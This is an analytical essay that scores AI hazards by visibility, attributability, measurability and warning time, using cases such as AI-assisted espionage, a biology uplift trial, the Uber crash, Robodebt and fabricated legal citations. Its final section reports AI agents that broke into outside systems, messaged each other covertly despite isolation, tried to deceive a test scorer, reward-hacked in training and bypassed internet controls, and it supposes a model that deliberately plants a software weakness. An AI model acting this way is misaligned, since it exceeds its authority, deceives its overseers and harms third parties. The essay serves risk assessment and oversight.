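In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity that it later identified as espionage, and on 13 November it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, a programming tool, into carrying out most of the operation. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press account, gives the main claims: the campaign targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and the AI system performed 80–90% of the intrusion work. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the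 attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

The attribution came from Anthropic's own threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse of the company's models. The team was well placed to say that someone had used Claude, because Anthropic runs the model and can examine the accounts involved. A targeted organisation could search its network for signs of a break-in, but those signs might not show whether a person or a program had chosen each step. An outsider would need records of what the attackers asked and what Claude did, and a rule for dividing an intrusion into units of work, to check the 80–90% figure. An intelligence agency might confirm the link to China from its own sources, though it might not say so publicly.

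No company gains much from announcing that its product helped spies, which makes the basic claim more credible. But Anthropic had recently argued that AI had reached an inflection point in cybersecurity, and the campaign supported that argument. Claude's involvement is therefore better established than the exact degree of automation or the identity of the group.

Even so, attribution was easier here than it could have been, because the attackers used a model that its developer could monitor. If they had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, no developer would have had records of its use. The November campaign alone might get a 3 for attributability, because Anthropic identified the system and named a culprit, but a state is unlikely to hand over its own spies. Attacks with a downloaded model would get a 1, so the hazard as a whole gets a 2.

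Visibility scores a 3. An attack that shuts down a hospital is obvious within hours, but spies try to leave a network unnoticed. In September 2025, the supplier of the tool the spies used was the first to notice a spying operation, and the public heard about it two months later.

AI's role is harder to measure in ransomware attacks than in fraud. In 2025 the FBI's IC3 received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Only 16 of them mentioned AI, and the losses in those 16 totaled zero. These figures don't show that ransomware gangs make little use of AI, because a company whose files are locked has no particular reason to know how the attackers wrote the software. The FBI also warns that its ransomware loss figures are artificially low, because they usually leave out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no amount.

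Another way to track misuse is to count the groups of attackers in developers' reports. Security researchers label these groups so that they can follow them from one report to the next. A malware library at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, lists one such label for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for the company's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. The rise could mean that more groups were misusing Claude, that Anthropic had become better at finding them, or that the later report covered more kinds of misuse.

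People can more reliably measure capability, meaning what a model can do in a test. When Anthropic announced the campaign, it said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. If that pace continued, capabilities would nearly quadruple in the time California's SB 53 took to go from introduction to taking effect. A developer's own measurement is weaker evidence than one that outsiders repeat. Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can help because they test models from several companies and have none of their own to sell.

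But harm doesn't necessarily follow the same trend as capability. The number of attacks also depends on how many criminals want to use a model and whether its safeguards stop them, and the damage depends on how well targets defend themselves. Two testers could agree exactly on a model's score and still disagree by a factor of ten about next year's losses. Capability trends raise measurability from 1 to 2 but do little to raise it further.

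They help more with warning time, because capabilities tend to show up in tests before criminals can make full use of them. Going by the dates of OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" designations, discussed earlier, a developer had about six months to spare and a legislature had too little time. Warning time gets a 3 because the signs are fairly clear but whether they come early enough depends on who has to respond.

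### AI-assisted biological weapons

No biological attack with an AI-assisted weapon is on record. The fear is that a chatbot could guide people through laboratory work they could not otherwise do, and that one of them would release a dangerous virus. Because there are no cases to count, researchers have to measure proxies, things they can observe now that ought to be related to the danger.

A written test is the easiest proxy to use. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now outperform experts on several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. But laboratory work also takes skills that are hard to write down, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in a laboratory.

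They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen users' requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

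The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that LLMs helped or hindered.

Other results slightly favoured the LLM group. Its members did better on four of the five tasks. At growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that an LLM multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes 1, which would mean no effect. Under the model, the probability that the effect is positive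 is 85.5%.

For the full core sequence, the model's estimate is a factor of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The factors of 1.4 on each of the three tasks would multiply to about 2.7 only if success at one task were unrelated to success at the others. In practice, some people are better at laboratory work and would often have passed all three tasks without help.

By the last week, participants with LLMs thought the models were less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without had become more confident that an LLM would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

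These results don't prove that LLMs are harmless in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial lost much of its power to detect an effect. If LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The results still make a very large effect on beginners unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025.

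The trial could understate or overstate the real danger. Newer models or better-trained users might gain more than these novices did, and a trained biologist might gain still more, since an expert can spot a wrong answer. But public users face safety filters that the participants did not, and a real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, equip a laboratory and join the steps into one project, all of which the trial left out. The evidence already concerned older models when Hong and colleagues published it, six months after the last session and in the same month that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

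The trial is valuable, yet measurability still gets a 1. Suppose that N people a year try to build a biological weapon, that each has a chance p of succeeding without AI, and that AI multiplies this chance by u. The expected number of successes is then

N × p × u.

The trial gives evidence about u for novices doing separate tasks. It gives little evidence about N, which could rise if AI encourages more people to try, or about p for a complete weapon. If one expert puts N × p at one in a hundred per year and another puts it at one in ten thousand, an agreed u of 1.4 raises both estimates by 40%, but they still differ by a factor of 100. Even for the trial itself, expert predictions were too high. In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, which implies that AI would more than double the rate.

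The other ratings have to be based on what an attack would probably look like. Visibility gets a 4 because an outbreak of serious disease would attract attention, although the first cases might be mistaken for a natural illness. A failed attempt might go unnoticed and so give no warning.

Attributability scores a 2. If investigators found the culprit, they might also find conversations with a chatbot on a computer or in the developer's records. They would then have to show that the chatbot had made a difference. Five people in the trial completed the core tasks with search engines and videos alone, so the developer's lawyer could easily argue that the culprit would have succeeded without the chatbot. It is similarly hard to attribute a case of lung cancer to asbestos, because lung cancer has other causes. Deepfake fraud is easier to attribute to AI because the fake itself is part of the crime.

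The signs of danger have come early, but they conflict. An official could conclude from the written tests that chatbots already know enough to help an attacker, or from the trial that beginners get little help from them. Because the signs are ambiguous, warning time can score at most a 3, and it loses another point because the first successful attack might be irreversible. Governments and developers have taken precautions anyway, and legibility alone does not explain why.

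### Frequent harms and rare ones

These three hazards have the same source and score within a point of each other on visibility. They differ mostly in measurability and warning time, in large part because some harms happen more often than others. Thousands of people report AI-related fraud every year, so statisticians can count cases and police gain experience in handling them. Each loss is also small enough for other people to learn from it. Arup lost HK$200 million, but Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20 million* reports that the company said its financial stability was unaffected. Biological attacks might not provide a similar series of survivable cases to learn from.

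Misuse is therefore the legible kind of AI risk only when its harms are frequent and small, and even deepfake fraud does not score a 5. Cyberattacks include both frequent, small harms and rare, large ones. Data thefts happen often enough for insurers and police to learn from them, but a first AI-run attack that disabled a national power grid would have few precedents, so estimates of its likelihood would be nearly as speculative as those for a biological weapon.

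## Accidents: car crashes and wrong automated decisions

Accidents are unintended, and the system that failed nearly always has an owner. Regulators know where to find a carmaker or a welfare agency, whereas police don't know where to find most fraudsters. Accidents should therefore be easy to see and trace. The two hazards rated here test that idea, because both have a known owner but one is much more visible than the other. A driverless car crashes on a public street, while a wrong decision about benefits reaches one person by post.

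| Hazard | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crash | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong automated decision on benefits | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

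Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

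Nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote this, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, completed its own inquiry. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. At the car's speed, she was then about 110 metres away. Once fully applied, the hardest braking the software allowed would have stopped the car in under 30 metres.

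The car therefore detected something in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and the operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car began to slow gently, and it was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. Uber had also deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

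Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right about the brakes, but their word "detected" overstates what the software could do. The NTSB does not list competition among the causes, so the evidence for a commercial motive is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account. That motive is consistent with Uber's explanation about false alarms, since a car that keeps braking unnecessarily makes a poor impression.

Investigators could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded it and Uber gave them the data. Deciding who was responsible was harder. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It also named Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars its reports as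 evidence in civil suits for damages.

Uber settled with the woman's family within two weeks. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The hazard gets a 4 for attributability because investigators identified the system and its owner immediately, although the criminal case took five years. It gets a 5 for visibility because the death, on a public road, was national news by the next day.

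### Who has to report a crash

Even a thorough investigation of one crash can't show how often such crashes happen. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report them. Until then NHTSA had only limited notice of these crashes, and what it learned varied by manufacturer, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

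The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system is designed to do all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. A "Level 2" driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. A company must report a crash that meets the criteria below if either system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

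| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an opened airbag, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Lesser crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something | No report |

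The duty applies only to companies that the order names, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving driver assistance. These are forecasts of how many reports companies will file, not counts of crashes. NHTSA publishes the crash reports, with some redactions, and updates them monthly. The release that runs to 15 May 2026 begins on 16 June 2025, when the latest version of the order took effect.

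Anyone can use these reports to calculate what share of a company's reported crashes involved an injury, or how many it reported in a month, but not its crashes per mile, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 20. If the first company's cars drove 50 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the first company's cars would be safer, with 2 crashes per million miles compared with the second's 10.

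In its May notice, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order's reporting requirements. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not designed to compare technologies on equal terms, and says it can request mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding defects, since ten similar crashes at left turns deserve an investigation whatever the mileage. But the public also wants to know whether these cars are safer than human drivers, and the order does not collect enough data to answer that. Outsiders can calculate crash rates for companies that publish their own mileage, such as Waymo, but they have to rely on the company's figures.

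Crash counts for driver assistance may also be incomplete. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it or the car transmits data. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Fully automated cars usually record far more data, so their counts should be more complete.

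Measurability gets a 4, mostly because of the order. Crashes were no harder to count in 2020 than in 2022, but in 2020 nobody required the companies to report them consistently. So a government can make a risk more legible without waiting for better science, and it can also reverse the change. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley on the 2025 amendment, mentions public speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. The administration kept it but eased some of the duties. The amendment added the $1,000 threshold and removed most duplicate reports, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not by itself mean fewer crashes. NHTSA now plans to turn the order into a regulation.

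Warning time gets a 4 because cars crash one at a time, and the regulator learns of serious crashes within days and can act against unsafe vehicles before most of the harm has happened. The score is not a 5 because cars in a fleet share software, so one bad update can put the same fault in all of them at once.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with their tax office records. Centrelink needed fortnightly earnings, but the tax office had annual figures. When a recipient did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

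Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. It therefore wrongly counts A$13,000 as income she failed to report while claiming benefits.

Staff had used averaging before, but they had checked cases by hand. With automation from 2016, reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. By December 2016 recipients were complaining publicly about debts they did not owe. In an April 2017 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, criticised how the agency treated people but did not address whether averaging was lawful.

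Terry Carney, a tribunal member, had already ruled on that question in March 2017, finding that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same complaint could not easily learn of the ruling. Each successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the method in place. Officials could take such appeals as a sign that the system for correcting mistakes was working.

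In November 2019, nearly three years after the first public complaints, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. In May 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

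Robodebt was probably easier to notice than most wrong benefit decisions, because so many people received letters within a few months. A system that wrongly refused one applicant in fifty would attract much less attention, and many of those refused would assume they did not qualify. Even under Robodebt, many people paid without knowing the calculation was wrong. Visibility therefore gets a 2.

Attributability gets a 3. Everyone knew which agency had sent the letters, but in 2023 a royal commission was still establishing which ministers and officials were responsible. Measurability also gets a 3. While the scheme ran, official figures counted the debts as money owed, so the government and its critics could not agree on how many were mistakes. Once the court case settled the law, Centrelink's records gave a fairly exact total. An agency willing to check could find out sooner by having staff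 recheck a random sample of decisions by hand.

The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not consistent with the law. The government therefore had an early and fairly clear warning, and the remedy was to stop sending letters. Warning time gets a 3 because the public and the tribunals saw only scattered disputes, which were ambiguous signs. Delay also did harm that refunds could not repair. Mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

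Robodebt was hardly AI in the modern sense, and its main fault lay in a simple division. It is good evidence that a pattern of harm can stay hidden even when the software is simple, because the secrecy of tribunal decisions and the burden on recipients did not depend on the technology. But it provides little evidence about how often a modern AI system would make mistakes, or whether it would make more than a human official.

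A modern system could make the pattern of errors harder to find. Robodebt applied the same wrong method to everyone, so a ruling on one woman's debt applied to the rest. A language model that read each claimant's file might misread a payslip in one case and overlook a medical letter in the next, and no single ruling would cover both. But if the agency kept the files and the model's answers, people could review thousands of old decisions, which would be harder if officials had made those decisions in their heads.

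### Invented cases in court

A chatbot asked for legal authorities may invent a court case with a plausible name and reference, and the mistake enters the public record when a lawyer cites that case in a court filing. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It also includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 99 decisions in May 2025, according to Hiltzik's *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (2025), and an estimated 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue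 Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. She also reports a decline during the year, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

Some of that decline may disappear as more cases are added to the database. Robert's figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held about 712 at the end of December, so more than 200 older cases must have been found since. The counts for the latest quarters could grow in the same way.

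The count also overrepresents mistakes that are easy to catch. An invented case can't be found in any law library, and Hicks describes a free tool that looks up citations. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point passes that check, so someone has to read the case to notice the error. If newer models invent fewer cases but misdescribe real ones as often as before, the database will overstate the improvement.

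Charlotin told Hiltzik that he could cover only the cases "where people got caught". He now thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but as with the crash reports, there is no denominator. Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so his count can't show what share of them contain made-up material.

Courts can quickly name the person responsible for a false citation, but they often don't know which system produced it. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the database's 587 US entries involving lawyers in October and found that 466 (79%) listed the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Judges have little need to know which tool was used, since lawyers must answer for whatever they sign. An opinion piece in National Magazine (2026) objects to this arrangement. It reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged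 at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, and that every institutional response was aimed at the people involved rather than the AI companies.

Fabricated references can get into medical journals when nobody has a strong reason to check them. Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, meaning that the title appeared in none of four large databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Language models are the likely cause, though the researchers do not rule out others, such as more activity by companies that sell fake papers.

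Unlike the court database, this audit has a denominator, so its rate is better evidence of a trend. Yet publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. A litigant gains from exposing an opponent's false citation, and the judge then has to deal with it, whereas a reader who finds one in a journal gains very little. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz himself nearly published a false citation that an AI app had added while he was polishing a paper. It got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed.

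### Does it help that someone owns the product?

Knowing who owns a system helps most when the harm is sudden and physical. After the crash in Tempe, Uber could not plausibly deny that something had gone wrong, because the damaged car carried its equipment. NHTSA could later write an effective order because it had a list of companies to address.

Robodebt had an equally obvious owner, but that did little to expose the pattern. The government ran the scheme, held the data and decided which tribunal rulings to appeal, so its ownership gave it more control over what outsiders could learn. Any one debt might have been a genuine overpayment or an isolated mistake, and the fault was clear only to someone who could compare many cases. False citations also weaken the claim that an obvious owner makes a harm easier to see, since courts routinely deal with them without knowing whose product was involved.

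Driverless cars can do statistical harm too. About 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven in 2024. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars were 50% more dangerous than that, with a true rate of 1.8. If deaths occur independently, the chance that the fleet would cover 100 million miles with no more than one death is

e^(−1.8) × (1 + 1.8) ≈ 0.46.

Nearly half the time, then, the more dangerous fleet would have a record that looked normal or better. Investigators might explain each of its crashes correctly and still not notice that there were too many. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they would reveal the difference sooner, but only to someone who also knew the mileage.

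## Misalignment: AI systems that pursue unintended aims

A misaligned AI system may behave better when it recognises a test, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it is for a driverless car, which drives the same way whether or not a regulator is counting its crashes. Yet some systems do little to hide their actions. In 2026, AI agents (models that can operate computers as well as write text) broke into several organisations while working on tasks that people had set for other purposes, and left records that investigators could read afterwards. The table rates unauthorised actions of this kind, as well as a hazard that leaves much less evidence, a deployed model whose unintended aims do not show in tests.

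| Hazard | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Deployed model with hidden aims | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

### How three intrusions became known

In May, one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during a security test. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, took control of some of its servers and downloaded private code.

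| Intrusion | Developer learned | Victim learned | Public learned | Days until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | By 13 July, through its own monitoring | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10–11 September, from OpenAI | 24 September, from the Australian government | 97 |
| Three companies, May | Late July, from the testing firm | From Google | 18 September, from the press | 110–140 |

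Hugging Face itself detected the attack, which was conspicuous. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Medicare intrusion involved one agent before dawn, and the government's systems failed to detect it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records.

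Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct three separate delays within the 97 days. During the first, which lasted up to 54 days, nobody knew about the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public, and staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later. In the remaining two weeks, officials confirmed the flaw and passed the news upwards, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, while a duty to report would have helped only with the second.

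(TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay before OpenAI told the government as 84 days. That runs from 18 June, the date in America when the agent got in, to 10 September, the date in Australia when the email arrived. On Australian time alone it was 83.)

The Gemini case became public only because journalists found out. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July. Google informed the three companies but saw no need for a public announcement because it believed its safety checks had worked as intended. It confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google had until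 then been one of the only AI developers without a disclosed security lapse. Someone comparing public records that summer might have thought Google's models were better behaved, but part of the difference was due to what the company chose to announce.

Visibility therefore gets a 3. Outsiders learned of all three intrusions, but two became public months late, and only Hugging Face noticed without help.

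Measurability gets a 2 because a count of known intrusions depends heavily on disclosure and on what counts as one incident. Irregular's tests led to similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a statistician would have to decide whether to count the one badly configured test, each developer or every company that an agent entered. Nobody outside the developers knows the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. Even a rate as low as one intrusion per hundred million runs would mean ten intrusions in every billion runs.

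### Naming the developer and naming the cause

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were tampering with the company's own systems. This activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI went public on 21 July and describes these steps in its technical report on the incident.

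Attributability gets a 4. In all three cases investigators could name the model's developer, and the developer did not deny it. Attribution is much harder for AI-enabled cyberattacks, where the people responsible try to stay hidden. The score falls short of 5 because the proof came largely from developers' own records, which would not exist for a downloaded model. In the Gemini case, Google and Irregular could also each blame the other.

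Finding the cause was harder, and the remedy depends on the cause. If testers configured a test badly, they can repair it. If a test rewarded cheating, its designers can change the scoring. But if training gave the model an unintended aim, a more secure test will only stop the model from acting on that aim during the test, and the model will still have the aim after release.

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of the three. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they went. Below, saying that agents "believed" or "knew" something means that they wrote it in that reasoning.

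The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a specified flaw to break into a program and bring back a hidden code as proof. The test's creators estimate that they made 30–40% of the tasks impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

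Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. They held off submitting it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could already have passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer and searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how it worked.

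METR concludes that understanding the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model classified the motives, and METR did not inspect the results in detail, so the ranking is less certain than it appears from these counts. OpenAI, which had access to the same agents' reasoning, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

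The two accounts agree that the agents were cheating. METR's evidence contradicts an earlier account in Fortune (2026), which held that the models did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Such hesitation was rare, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part.

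The agents looked for another way to pass because the tasks were impossible, but that doesn't explain why they continued after recognising that Hugging Face was off limits. OpenAI partly blames training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In later reviews, OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the attack. It calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

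METR did not examine the training. The Decoder reports that METR has said a proper investigation should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR had six days on site. OpenAI set the dates in scope and agreed seven questions with METR, six of which closely matched questions METR had already published. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it marked any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR admits that, when it edited the report, it kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

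The Gemini intrusions look more like an accident. Irregular had left internet access open by mistake, and in one case Gemini's fictional target shared its name with a real company. Google's head of security engineering said the model mistook the real sites for part of the test. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google does not consider the behaviour misalignment and says Gemini stopped each time it realised its mistake. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) also attributes the intrusions to human error.

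This explanation is plausible, though it depends on Google's account of what the model recognised and when. The misconfiguration also can't explain everything that happened in Irregular's tests. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop once it realised it was in real companies' systems. The tests may have differed in other ways, but if similar mistakes by the testers led to different behaviour, some of the difference probably came from the models.

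The Medicare case falls somewhere between the other two. The agent was trying to answer the question it had been given, so its goal was the intended one and only its means were unauthorised. That counts as misalignment if a developer's intentions include limits on how a task gets done. They surely do, since nobody who asks for a report on health spending wants it done through a break-in. Unlike Gemini, the agent also had no fictional target to confuse with a real one.

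In OpenAI's follow-up experiments, the tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when the tests used the instructions and software that accompany the company's public products. This evidence is preliminary and comes from the company whose product was tested. The result is encouraging for people who use those products, but it also suggests that a model's behavior in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in another, which makes hidden aims harder to measure.

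### Nine days late

OpenAI had signs of trouble about two months before 11 July. On 8 May, an agent in training that had been given an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through the controls that kept it off the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May, agents had got online without permission, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity.

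The signs became stronger as the attack approached. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity took the service down, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day agents were online again.

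The formula for the margin, M = W − R, can be applied here with unusual precision. From the alert of 27 June to the start of the attack is 14 days, so W = 14. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, 23 days after the same alert, so R = 23 and

M = 14 − 23 = −9 days.

Counting from any of the May signs adds the same number of days to W and R, so M is still −9. The remedy itself took very little of this time. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI stopped the test by the following day. If it had acted as fast on 27 June, it would have had about 13 days to spare.

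Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. But a research environment with tens of thousands of agents produces plenty of odd behaviour, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant. The asbestos inspectors had a similar problem, because the early signs they saw could also be read as harmless.

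A government was in a worse position than OpenAI because all these signs were inside the company. Warning time gets a 3. The early intrusions did limited damage that their victims could mostly repair, and each gives governments warning of later ones, but outsiders learn of the best signs late, and those signs remain open to dispute.

### Aims that do not show in tests

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents wrote down what they were doing. A model with a hidden aim might not leave such a record. Suppose a deployed model helps write a bank's payment software and deliberately leaves a weakness in it. Months later, money disappears. The bank's engineers find the weakness but assume it was a mistake, because programmers and models both often make similar ones.

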